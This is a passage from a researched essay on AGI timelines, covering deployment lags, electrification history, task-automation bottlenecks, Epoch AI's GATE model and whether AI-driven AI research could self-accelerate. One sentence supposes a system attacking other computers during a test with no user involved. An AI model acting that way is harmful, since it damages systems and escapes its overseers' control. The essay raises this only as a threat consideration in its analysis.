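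The expert panel had a similar experience in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That exceeded the public's forecast and was more than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected, with over seven months left in the year.

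These misses do not show that the long-range dates are too late by a similar proportion. Benchmarks test the easily checked kind of work that AI does best, and a panel that underestimates the next score may still be right about when AI will be able to do a psychotherapist's job. Forecasts of human-level AI have also been too early. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, in which about one in six expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built.

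Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also give reason to doubt that researchers work out their long-range dates from shorter-range ones. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. But Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel, moved earlier by an average of one year, and eleven of them moved later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI far more than their estimates for specific tasks.

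## The objection from deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even if forecasters agreed on a definition of AGI and correctly predicted the year a company would build it, we would still know very little about when the world would change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose profound effects took decades to appear. A follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, concludes that if a company declares it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to act differently.

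Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people put new AI abilities to use slowly, and they do not expect AI to stop improving. They therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called it strange that interest in their work rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025.

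### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when a developer builds it.
2. A model is not yet a product. Somebody has to build an application that suits a particular job.
3. Where mistakes are expensive, the product also has to be reliable, and developers can only find out whether it is by trying it carefully on real cases.
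4. Regulation, legal liability and professional rules limit how fast organisations can hand such work over.
5. The largest gains come after organisations rearrange their work around the product, which takes years of trial and error.
6. A more capable model does not make these steps much shorter.
7. Therefore, no level of capability, including AGI, will suddenly transform the economy.

The second premise is true of only some products. Language models have made translation apps almost trivial to build. But the system that recommends posts on a social network still needs roughly a million lines of ordinary code around the model.

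For the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learn from their own experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone and developers have to expand each round of testing cautiously.

The best example of hidden unreliability in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

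Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, and none use the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. But simple methods may predict such things about as well as complicated ones do. If so, organisations had little to gain from switching, and their slowness doesn't show that they would be slow to adopt a system that was clearly better.

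The sixth premise matters most, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend it explicitly in their guide. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. For example, a cleverer model does not shorten a clinical trial in which doctors must follow patients for five years. But it might shorten the time a hospital needs to write software or train its staff, and most replies to Narayanan and Kapoor are about steps like these.

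### Why they reject the comparison with the atomic bomb

People often talk about AGI as the goal of a new Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb was a good milestone for two reasons that do not apply to AGI. Its explosion made the scientists' success obvious to everyone, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. Applying sixteen definitions of AGI to GPT-6 Astra did not produce a single answer on whether it qualifies, which supports their view that the arrival of AGI will not be obvious.

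They go further and call it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work. They say that whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. But human researchers also need permission, and a tester could compare the two under the same rules. A ban on AI researchers would prevent deployment without making the AI less capable. The example is good evidence that capability does not guarantee impact, but it does not show that capability is meaningless before it has an impact.

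### One date for AGI and another for its effects

Sarma and colleagues treat the arrival of a capability, its deployment and its effects on society as separate stages, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the gap between the first stage and the last will be long even if the capability arrives very early.

The example doesn't show whether the gap depends on how capable the AI is. If organisations need 15 years to adapt to any new technology, an AGI that arrives in 2032 instead of 2030 would have its main effects in 2047 instead of 2045. If more capable systems are easier to adopt, a company that waited until 2032 for a much better system might see the effects by 2040, sooner than it would have with the 2030 system. Anyone who adds a fixed delay to an AGI forecast assumes that the sixth premise is true.

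Sarma and colleagues suggest that different decisions should depend on different stages. Governments can often wait for measurable changes in employment before they adjust education or labour policy, but they cannot wait that long to guard against a system that helps people make weapons, because it may be dangerous as soon as it exists.

### What happened when factories got electricity

The main historical evidence for a long gap comes from factories. Economists in the 1980s were puzzled that computers were spreading without much visible effect on productivity, and the economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed out that electricity had once presented the same puzzle. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent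 of the power driving factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David estimates that electrification took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent.

Productivity lagged because of how factories were built. According to History News Network's account of David's paper, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine so that its power could reach them, even if this meant carrying half-finished goods up and down the building.

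Many owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping the belts. This saved some energy but did not change how the work was done. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved between 1880 and 1930 to motors that drove individual machines. This let industry produce more from the same labour and capital. Factories could now arrange machines in the order workers needed them and stop one without stopping the rest. Owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy.

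Factory owners delayed electrifying because a working steam factory was worth keeping until it wore out, and nobody yet knew the best design for an electric one. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, nearly 40 years after the first power stations.

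A company that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its procedures is like a factory with one big electric motor. Suppose an insurer uses AI to write its claims letters in seconds, but every letter still waits three days for a manager's signature. Customers will hardly notice the faster writing until the insurer changes who has to sign.

But the 40 years probably overstate the delay that would follow AGI. Motors got better and electricity got cheaper during that time, so factory owners in 1881 did not yet have the technology that transformed factories in the 1920s. Part of the delay was the time engineers took to improve the invention. For AI, much of that improvement would happen before AGI, and only the reorganisation of work would have to come after it.

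### Software does not need new wires

The most obvious reply is that AI spreads through networks that already exist. An electric motor had to be made, shipped and installed, but a company can release a new AI model to everyone with an internet connection on the same day. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as a reason not to assume that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did.

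Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they mean only that people can get the product, not that they use it regularly for work. They also object to a popular chart comparing ChatGPT's first two months with the early growth of other services. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. They say that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

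That last comparison is rough, because the 100 million was an outside estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI usually reports weekly users. Growth also picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, objects that the essay's comparisons of adoption are selective, and argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought about. Even so, 800 million people could be asking a few questions a week with very little change in how firms work.

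Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant release has probably made AI spread slightly faster, and they think it also explains why the spread feels so fast. People who got the internet in the 1990s often heard about it years before they could afford a computer, and in the meantime they could try it at work or at a friend's house. People who hear about a new use for AI can try it immediately, so they repeatedly have to decide whether to do so.

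### AI as a new employee

A stronger reply is that AGI would resemble a skilled immigrant worker rather than a motor. If it could do every part of a human job better and more cheaply, a firm could employ it much as it employs such a worker, who needs a few weeks to settle in but no redesign of the building. It could read the same emails as everyone else, ask colleagues how things work, and pick up unwritten habits. If existing firms hesitated, AI systems could run new ones and take their customers.

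Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. They point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that an AI company cannot easily collect it because firms want to keep their data private. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may therefore have to teach the AI separately.

This is a good objection to current systems, which learn poorly on the job. But human employees also have to learn unwritten rules, and they usually manage it within months. Whether AGI could do the same depends on the definition. METR's version can complete expert projects that last months, so it would probably have to learn a good deal as it worked. But a system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter by doing most valuable work in short, well-specified pieces, and a firm would have to reorganise itself to supply work in that form.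 The comparison with human employees therefore works for demanding definitions of AGI, but much less well for easy ones.

Even an ideal AI employee would need permission to do some jobs. A hospital cannot let an unlicensed person operate on patients, however skilled, and the same would presumably apply to a machine. But most office jobs require no licence, so licensing would slow adoption much more in medicine than in marketing.

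### AI that helps to deploy itself

AI might also shorten the delay by doing the work of deployment itself. It could write the software that connects a model to a firm's records, train the staff, and suggest better ways to organise the work. Sarma and colleagues give this as a reason why sufficiently capable systems might compress the three stages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry would normally need three years to build products, four to test them and get approval, and eight to reorganise, for a total of 15 years. If AI made building ten times as fast and halved the time needed to reorganise, but did not speed up testing and approval, the total would fall to 8.3 years (0.3 + 4 + 4). Testing and approval would then take up nearly half of the total. In an industry that needed no testing or approval, the same speedups would reduce the total from 11 years to 4.3.

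People still do much of this work. OpenAI employs "Forward Deployed Engineers" who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere adopt its models. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies have accepted that they must build products and encourage adoption, instead of counting on AGI to remove the obstacles. The engineers' work is fair evidence about the models of 2025, which relied on people for deployment, but not about systems that could do the engineers' jobs.

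### Harms that need one user, or none

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for some of AI's dangers. Thousands of hospitals have to change before AI transforms medicine, but a single criminal with a capable enough model could attack a hospital's computers. The model need not be reliable either, since an attack that fails nine times out of ten may still be worthwhile. Other dangers don't depend on adoption by customers. A system could attack other computers during a test, with no user involved, and a company could use AI only to speed up its own research.

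Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing a system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world around it. A model may be able to plan a factory, but it cannot order the materials unless somebody gives it access to money and suppliers. They argue that people can keep control of this access however capable the system is, and that businesses have strong incentives not to use AI without adequate oversight.

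This is a reasonable account of what a careful firm would do. But a firm's caution does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm, and the account assumes that developers can reliably limit what a system can reach. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever the source of the attack. These defences also take time to build, so slow adoption could be dangerous if attackers adopted AI faster than defenders did.

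Slow adoption would also make rapid progress inside AI companies harder to notice. Sarma and colleagues point out that economic statistics would look normal if few firms used the new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they favour early-warning systems for it. They add that the arrival of AGI would not serve as a warning, because AGI and recursive self-improvement could each occur without the other.

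### Agreement on the date can hide disagreement about everything else

Sceptics and people who fear superintelligence used to disagree about when AGI would arrive. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra argues that many of them now expect it within about ten years but still disagree about what it will do. She suspects that many sceptics expect AGI to arrive very early but AI to transform the world very late.

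She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, these fields would make in each calendar year.

| View | What follows full automation of the scientists' intellectual work |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves itself for some months with little visible change in physical technology, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or less |
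| Slow takeoff | AI also has to automate the factories that make its chips and equipment, so progress is more gradual, but the world is unrecognisable within years |
| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or merely keeps its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed down |

Two people could both forecast 2028 and expect very different futures, because they expect different rates of progress. If the fields made 1.2 years of progress each calendar year, 12 years' worth would take ten years. If they made 50 years of progress each year, it would take about three months. Cotra thinks that different estimates of this rate are behind many disagreements about policy. A six-month lead in AI would decide a war if it produced weapons centuries ahead of the enemy's, but it would hardly matter if research went only slightly faster.

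Cotra notes that the people with the earliest dates for AGI are disproportionately likely to use a mild definition of it. This makes them appear to expect a longer wait between AGI and superintelligence than they would if they used a stricter one.

Cotra's yardstick counts discoveries and improvements rather than their use, so it does not settle the dispute about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI would produce a century's worth of battery improvements in a year and still expect carmakers to take a decade to change their factories. To compare their view with Cotra's, a forecaster would need to predict both how fast inventions appear and how fast people adopt them.

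### What the numbers measure

Figures on adoption can support either side, depending on what they count. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* assigns each stage its own measure. Models are measured with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help users, adoption with surveys, and the final effects with economic indicators. Evidence of one stage does not establish the next, so a survey of users cannot show that the economy has changed.

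A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 percent. But AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, from which the study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI made the hours in which people used it about 25 percent more productive (0.125/0.5). The overall gain was small because people used AI for so few of their working hours.

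People may also use only the simplest version of a product. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The publisher O'Reilly gives that figure for free users and puts the share of paying users below 7 percent. GPT-5 then sharply increased the use of these models by switching to them automatically. In this case, a product change quickly removed an obstacle that had looked like a human habit that would be slow to change.

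In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this includes uses such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Both shares may well be higher now, but a survey that counts all uses together would not show how often AI affects a diagnosis.

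Sarma and colleagues report a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within its abilities, but performed substantially worse when they were not. A firm therefore has to learn which tasks to give to the AI, and this takes time even if the software is available immediately.

AI is unusually good at programming, so programming should be the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But faster coding does not automatically speed up the rest of a developer's work, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding users.

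Developers may misjudge whether AI saves them time. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then and may well save the same programmers time today. The trial is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

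Researchers in Denmark found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Sarma and colleagues note two possible explanations. AI may be slow to change anything, or the economy may be at the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend money and time on training and reorganisation and benefit only years later. Electricity would have looked equally disappointing in 1900. The weak results so far are therefore evidence against a sudden transformation that has already begun, but they are weak evidence of how large the eventual one will be.

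### How fast adoption and slow impact fit together

AI's economic impact depends on several quantities multiplied together, but headlines about adoption usually report only the share of people who use it. Suppose 80 percent of a firm's employees use AI for 5 percent of their working hours, and it makes those hours 25 percent more productive. The firm gains 1 percent (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25). If half of the time saved goes into work that has no value, the useful gain is 0.5 percent. AI would then have made almost no difference to the firm, even though four fifths of the staff had adopted it.

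Higher productivity does not always lead to better outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in law and scientific research, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive, but the court does not reach a better decision and may take longer to decide.

The same multiplication shows how the impact could grow quickly after a slow start. If the employees in the example used AI for 50 percent of their hours instead of 5, the gain would be ten times as large without a single new user. Dependable AI employees could cause this change faster than electric motors changed factories, because most of the staff would already have the software. The change would show up much sooner in the share of working hours in which people use AI than in the number of users, which could hardly rise further.

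## The objection from economic bottlenecks and feedback

Even if every firm adopted a new AI system the day it was released, the economy might grow slowly, because output also depends on work the system cannot do. Feedback is another economic problem for staged timelines. Capability leads to deployment, but the money and experience companies gain from deployment also help them build the next capability.

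### Output depends on the remaining work

Suppose a workshop makes tables, and each table takes 100 hours of human work. Every task is necessary, and none can replace another. Extra tabletops, for example, don't make up for missing legs. Machines then take over the tasks that fill half of those hours, at negligible cost, and the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each table now needs only 50 hours of human work, so the same staff can make twice as many.

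If machines take over a share f of the hours, each unit of output needs only 1 − f of the human work it needed before, so the same workforce can produce at most 1/(1 − f) times as much. Automating 50 percent of the work at most doubles output, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by at most 10. The limit disappears only when f reaches 100 percent, and growth then depends on energy, materials and how fast machines can build more machines.

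The actual gain could be smaller, because machines cost money and workers may lack the skills for the remaining jobs. If none of the displaced workers can do those jobs, the rest of the staff finish no more tables than before.

Defining AGI by "most work" therefore implies a very different economy from defining it by "every task". A system that did 51 percent of the work would be AGI under OpenAI's charter, or as Sarma and colleagues define it, but it could only about double output. If that doubling were spread over ten years, growth would be about 7 percent a year, and the extra growth would then stop. A system that could do every task would not have this limit. Anyone who expects explosive growth soon after AGI needs a definition close to "every task", or a reason to think that systems able to do every task will quickly follow those able to do most work.

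The share must also be measured in hours rather than tasks. In the earlier example of a clinic, an AI system did three of the five tasks, but these took up only 40 percent of the hours. The clinic could therefore treat at most about 1.7 times as many patients, and only if the people who read scans retrained as nurses and cleaners.

The last tasks to be automated have the largest effect. Automating 95 percent of work instead of 90 percent doubles the limit, from 10 to 20, the same proportional gain as automating the first half of all work.

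### Partial substitution and weak links

Fixed proportions are a harsh assumption, because people can often make do with less of one thing if they have more of another. A hospital that is short of nurses can use more monitors, up to a point. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when proportions are fixed and rises as tasks become easier to swap. A standard production function combines the amounts of all the tasks as follows:

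Output = (average of (amount of each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is between 0 and 1, ρ is negative. As machines do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, those amounts raised to the power ρ shrink to zero, so only the human tasks limit output. If the displaced workers move to those tasks, output can rise by a factor of at most (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)). If they stay out of work, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead.

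| Share automated | Fixed proportions (σ = 0), workers move | Some substitution (σ = 0.5), workers move | Some substitution (σ = 0.5), workers do not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit on output, because doing enough of the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of the others. The elasticity therefore matters about as much as the share of work that AI can do, but it cannot be inferred from a forecast of AGI.

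Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which worked out when automation could make growth accelerate. It found that automation can continue forever without an explosion in growth. If production needs every task in fixed proportions and machines take over 5 percent of the remaining work every year, the limit on output rises by about 5 percent a year, even after 45 years, when people do only a tenth of the original work. Growth would be faster only if machines took over an increasing share of the remaining work each year, or all of it.

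### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. In his main calculation, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably affect within the decade, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The result was a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade.

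Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023. The cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots and similar tools, and the share of tasks from studies of what AI could then do at a profit. The size of that share matters far more than any assumption about bottlenecks. Even if machines did 4.6 percent of all work perfectly and at no cost, the formula for fixed proportions would allow a gain of only 4.8 percent. If the share were 50 percent, it would allow a doubling. Acemoglu did not estimate the effects of AGI, though his figure could still prove accurate for the decade if firms adopt AI slowly.

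Later forecasts still vary widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent.

### Revenue and use help to build the next system

AI companies use revenue from one generation of models to buy chips for the next. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop in which better AI produces more output, the output pays for more computing power, and the computing power produces better AI. The loop can work inside a single firm long before AI visibly affects GDP, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

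If revenue from AI products funds larger training runs, the date of a capability depends on deployment. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest training run. If the computing power of the largest run grows fourfold a year, AGI is five years away. If customers are slow to adopt AI, revenue disappoints, and growth falls to twofold a year, AGI is ten years away. A very profitable product could instead bring AGI forward. A staged timeline that puts deployment after capability leaves out this effect.

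The link between revenue and computing power is still loose. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend, so budgets depend more on what investors expect than on what customers pay. Companies can therefore keep building for some time while adoption is slow, but they depend on investors staying optimistic. Public opposition can also interrupt the loop. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

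When people use a system, they also supply data and expose its failures. The flaws in Epic's sepsis tool, for example, emerged only once hospitals were using it. A company with customers can collect examples of such failures and train on them, rather than guess where its system will go wrong. This feedback matters more if Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, a view that Cunningham and colleagues list among the reasons to doubt a rapid acceleration.

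### A model that combines bottlenecks and feedback

The research organisation Epoch AI built a computer model with both mechanisms. Its paper, *GATE* (2025), takes its name from "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model". The model repeats these steps:

1. Society spends money on chips and on research into better hardware and software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only new chips. Expanding very quickly costs more per chip.
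2. The result is a stock of effective compute, which society divides between training AI and running it.
3. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. If going from the threshold to full automation took a 100,000-fold increase, each tenfold step would automate a fifth of the tasks that people still did at the threshold.
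4. Computing power for running AI supplies "digital workers" for the tasks that AI can do.
5. Human and digital workers produce output together with physical capital and a fixed resource such as land. The model combines tasks with the production function above and keeps σ below 1, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.
6. Society consumes some of the output and invests the remainder, and the cycle starts again.

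The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, highlights that digital workers in effect let an economy accumulate labour, as it does factories. The supply of human workers grows slowly however much anyone spends, but people can invest in more digital workers.

Epoch AI reports that, in its model, economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. Even with conservative settings, there is enough effective compute in the model to automate most tasks within two decades. In a later post, Epoch AI says that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them.

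The result for 30 percent is consistent with the formula, because the formula limits the level of output, while Epoch AI reports a rate of growth. If proportions are fixed, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise total output by only 43 percent. If automation then rises from 30 to 42 percent of tasks in one year, the limit on output rises by about 21 percent in that year. That source of growth ends if automation stops at 42 percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also mentions temporary growth from rapid automation. The result therefore depends on how fast AI moves on to further tasks, and does not apply to every economy in which machines do 30 percent of the work.

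That speed is largely an assumption. Epoch AI assumes that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate every task, so the model cannot test whether some tasks will resist automation. It ranks tasks by difficulty alone, without separating physical work from mental work, and it leaves out shortages of training data. It also replaces competing companies with a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit. *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its results much higher than real markets would produce, because a real company captures only part of the value of its research. Users can turn on a correction for this, and another that makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go.

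Other simplifications probably make the results too low. The model holds general technology constant, so AI in it cannot speed up medicine or materials science. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, considers some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

The hosts of an economics podcast were sceptical of the model's default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*). Such growth now looks extremely unlikely, because world output is still growing by roughly 3 percent a year. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

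### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The shortest feedback loop is AI improving AI research, which does not depend on customers. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work. Two of them explain in METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for faster-than-exponential growth or for fully autonomous research. They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

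In their main calculation, the answer is yes if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. When efficiency triples, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 7 points.
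- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. Hardly any direct evidence exists.

The third quantity, the increase in research per point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that value, 7 extra points roughly triple research effort, just enough for the next tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

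Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual value from two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

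Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

The conclusion also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold a year. If tenfold growth replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. METR's note calls the calculation "very loose", and its two writers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

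METR's later report on the speed-up at Anthropic does not settle whether the speed-up is self-sustaining, because the company's computing power was still growing. An acceleration that needs more chips every year is not self-sustaining as Cunningham and colleagues use the term.

Bottlenecks can appear inside a laboratory for the same reason as in the table workshop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that process becomes, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress is fast for a period, then ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples, and leaves open how soon the robots could reach the higher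 ones.

Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would have to share the chips needed to run them. By one estimate, 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two other possible bottlenecks, people's capacity to review results and the delay before a better model makes research more productive. If that delay is long, even a strong feedback loop could take years to become visible.

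The research loop might also speed up without the economy speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output. AI might become excellent at work that is easy to check, including much of AI research, while improving slowly at work such as running a clinic. In this extreme form of jaggedness, an AI company would pass several research milestones in quick succession, with little progress toward the milestones for ordinary jobs.

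The economic loops could also make up for a weak research loop. In their fuller model, Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the loops, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1. Their rough figures put the research loop at about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5, where 0.087 is the 9 percent per point expressed as a continuous rate). The loops through revenue, chips and data would have to add more than 0.44. Nobody has measured them well enough to know whether they do, and they would take longer than the research loop because companies have to sell products and build data centres.

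### Cheaper tokens and cheaper work

Bottlenecks and feedback both depend on how much AI costs to run. The date of AGI also depends on this cost under any definition that includes a cost condition, such as "more cheaply" in the survey definition of HLMI.

Prices for a given level of performance are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and another estimate of a factor of 13. Some of the fall comes from price competition, so they cautiously assume that the cost of computing falls fourfold each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

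These figures cover work that some model can already do. The newest capabilities may not get cheaper in the same way, because stronger models may need much more computing power. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a forum post, reports the sceptics' point that newer models use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) to reason about each answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a model uses 30 times as many tokens, the answer costs three times as much.

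An employer cares about the cost of a completed task, which also includes failures and checking:

Cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $2, a person spends $10 worth of time checking it, and half of the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $24. If the price of AI falls by 90 percent, the cost per completed task falls only to $20.40, because most of the cost is checking. Making the AI reliable enough to succeed every time would save much more, and making it reliable enough to need no checking would save more still.

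Evidence on this measure is much scarcer than evidence on prices. The Decoder describes a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people worked about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, at a cost of about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that did not work, so a fair comparison has to include the AI's failures too. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a version that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder calls AI agents' contributions so far small. The study covers one unusual task and its estimate for people is very uncertain, so it gives little idea of what AI would cost in an ordinary job.

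Total spending is rising even as prices fall. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart shows that falling prices need not make AI labour cheap for its heaviest users. It does not show that tasks became more expensive, because the researchers may have been getting far more done. There is strong evidence that today's abilities will become cheap, but only weak evidence on whether the first system able to do every job will cost less than the people it could replace.

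### Automating the bottlenecks

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI could automate the bottlenecks too. Genewein and colleagues note that if people still have to do some of the mental work, those tasks will become bottlenecks and the pressure to automate them will rise. Under the formula, when machines do 90 percent of all work, an invention that takes over half of the rest doubles the economy's potential output, so its owner could make a fortune.

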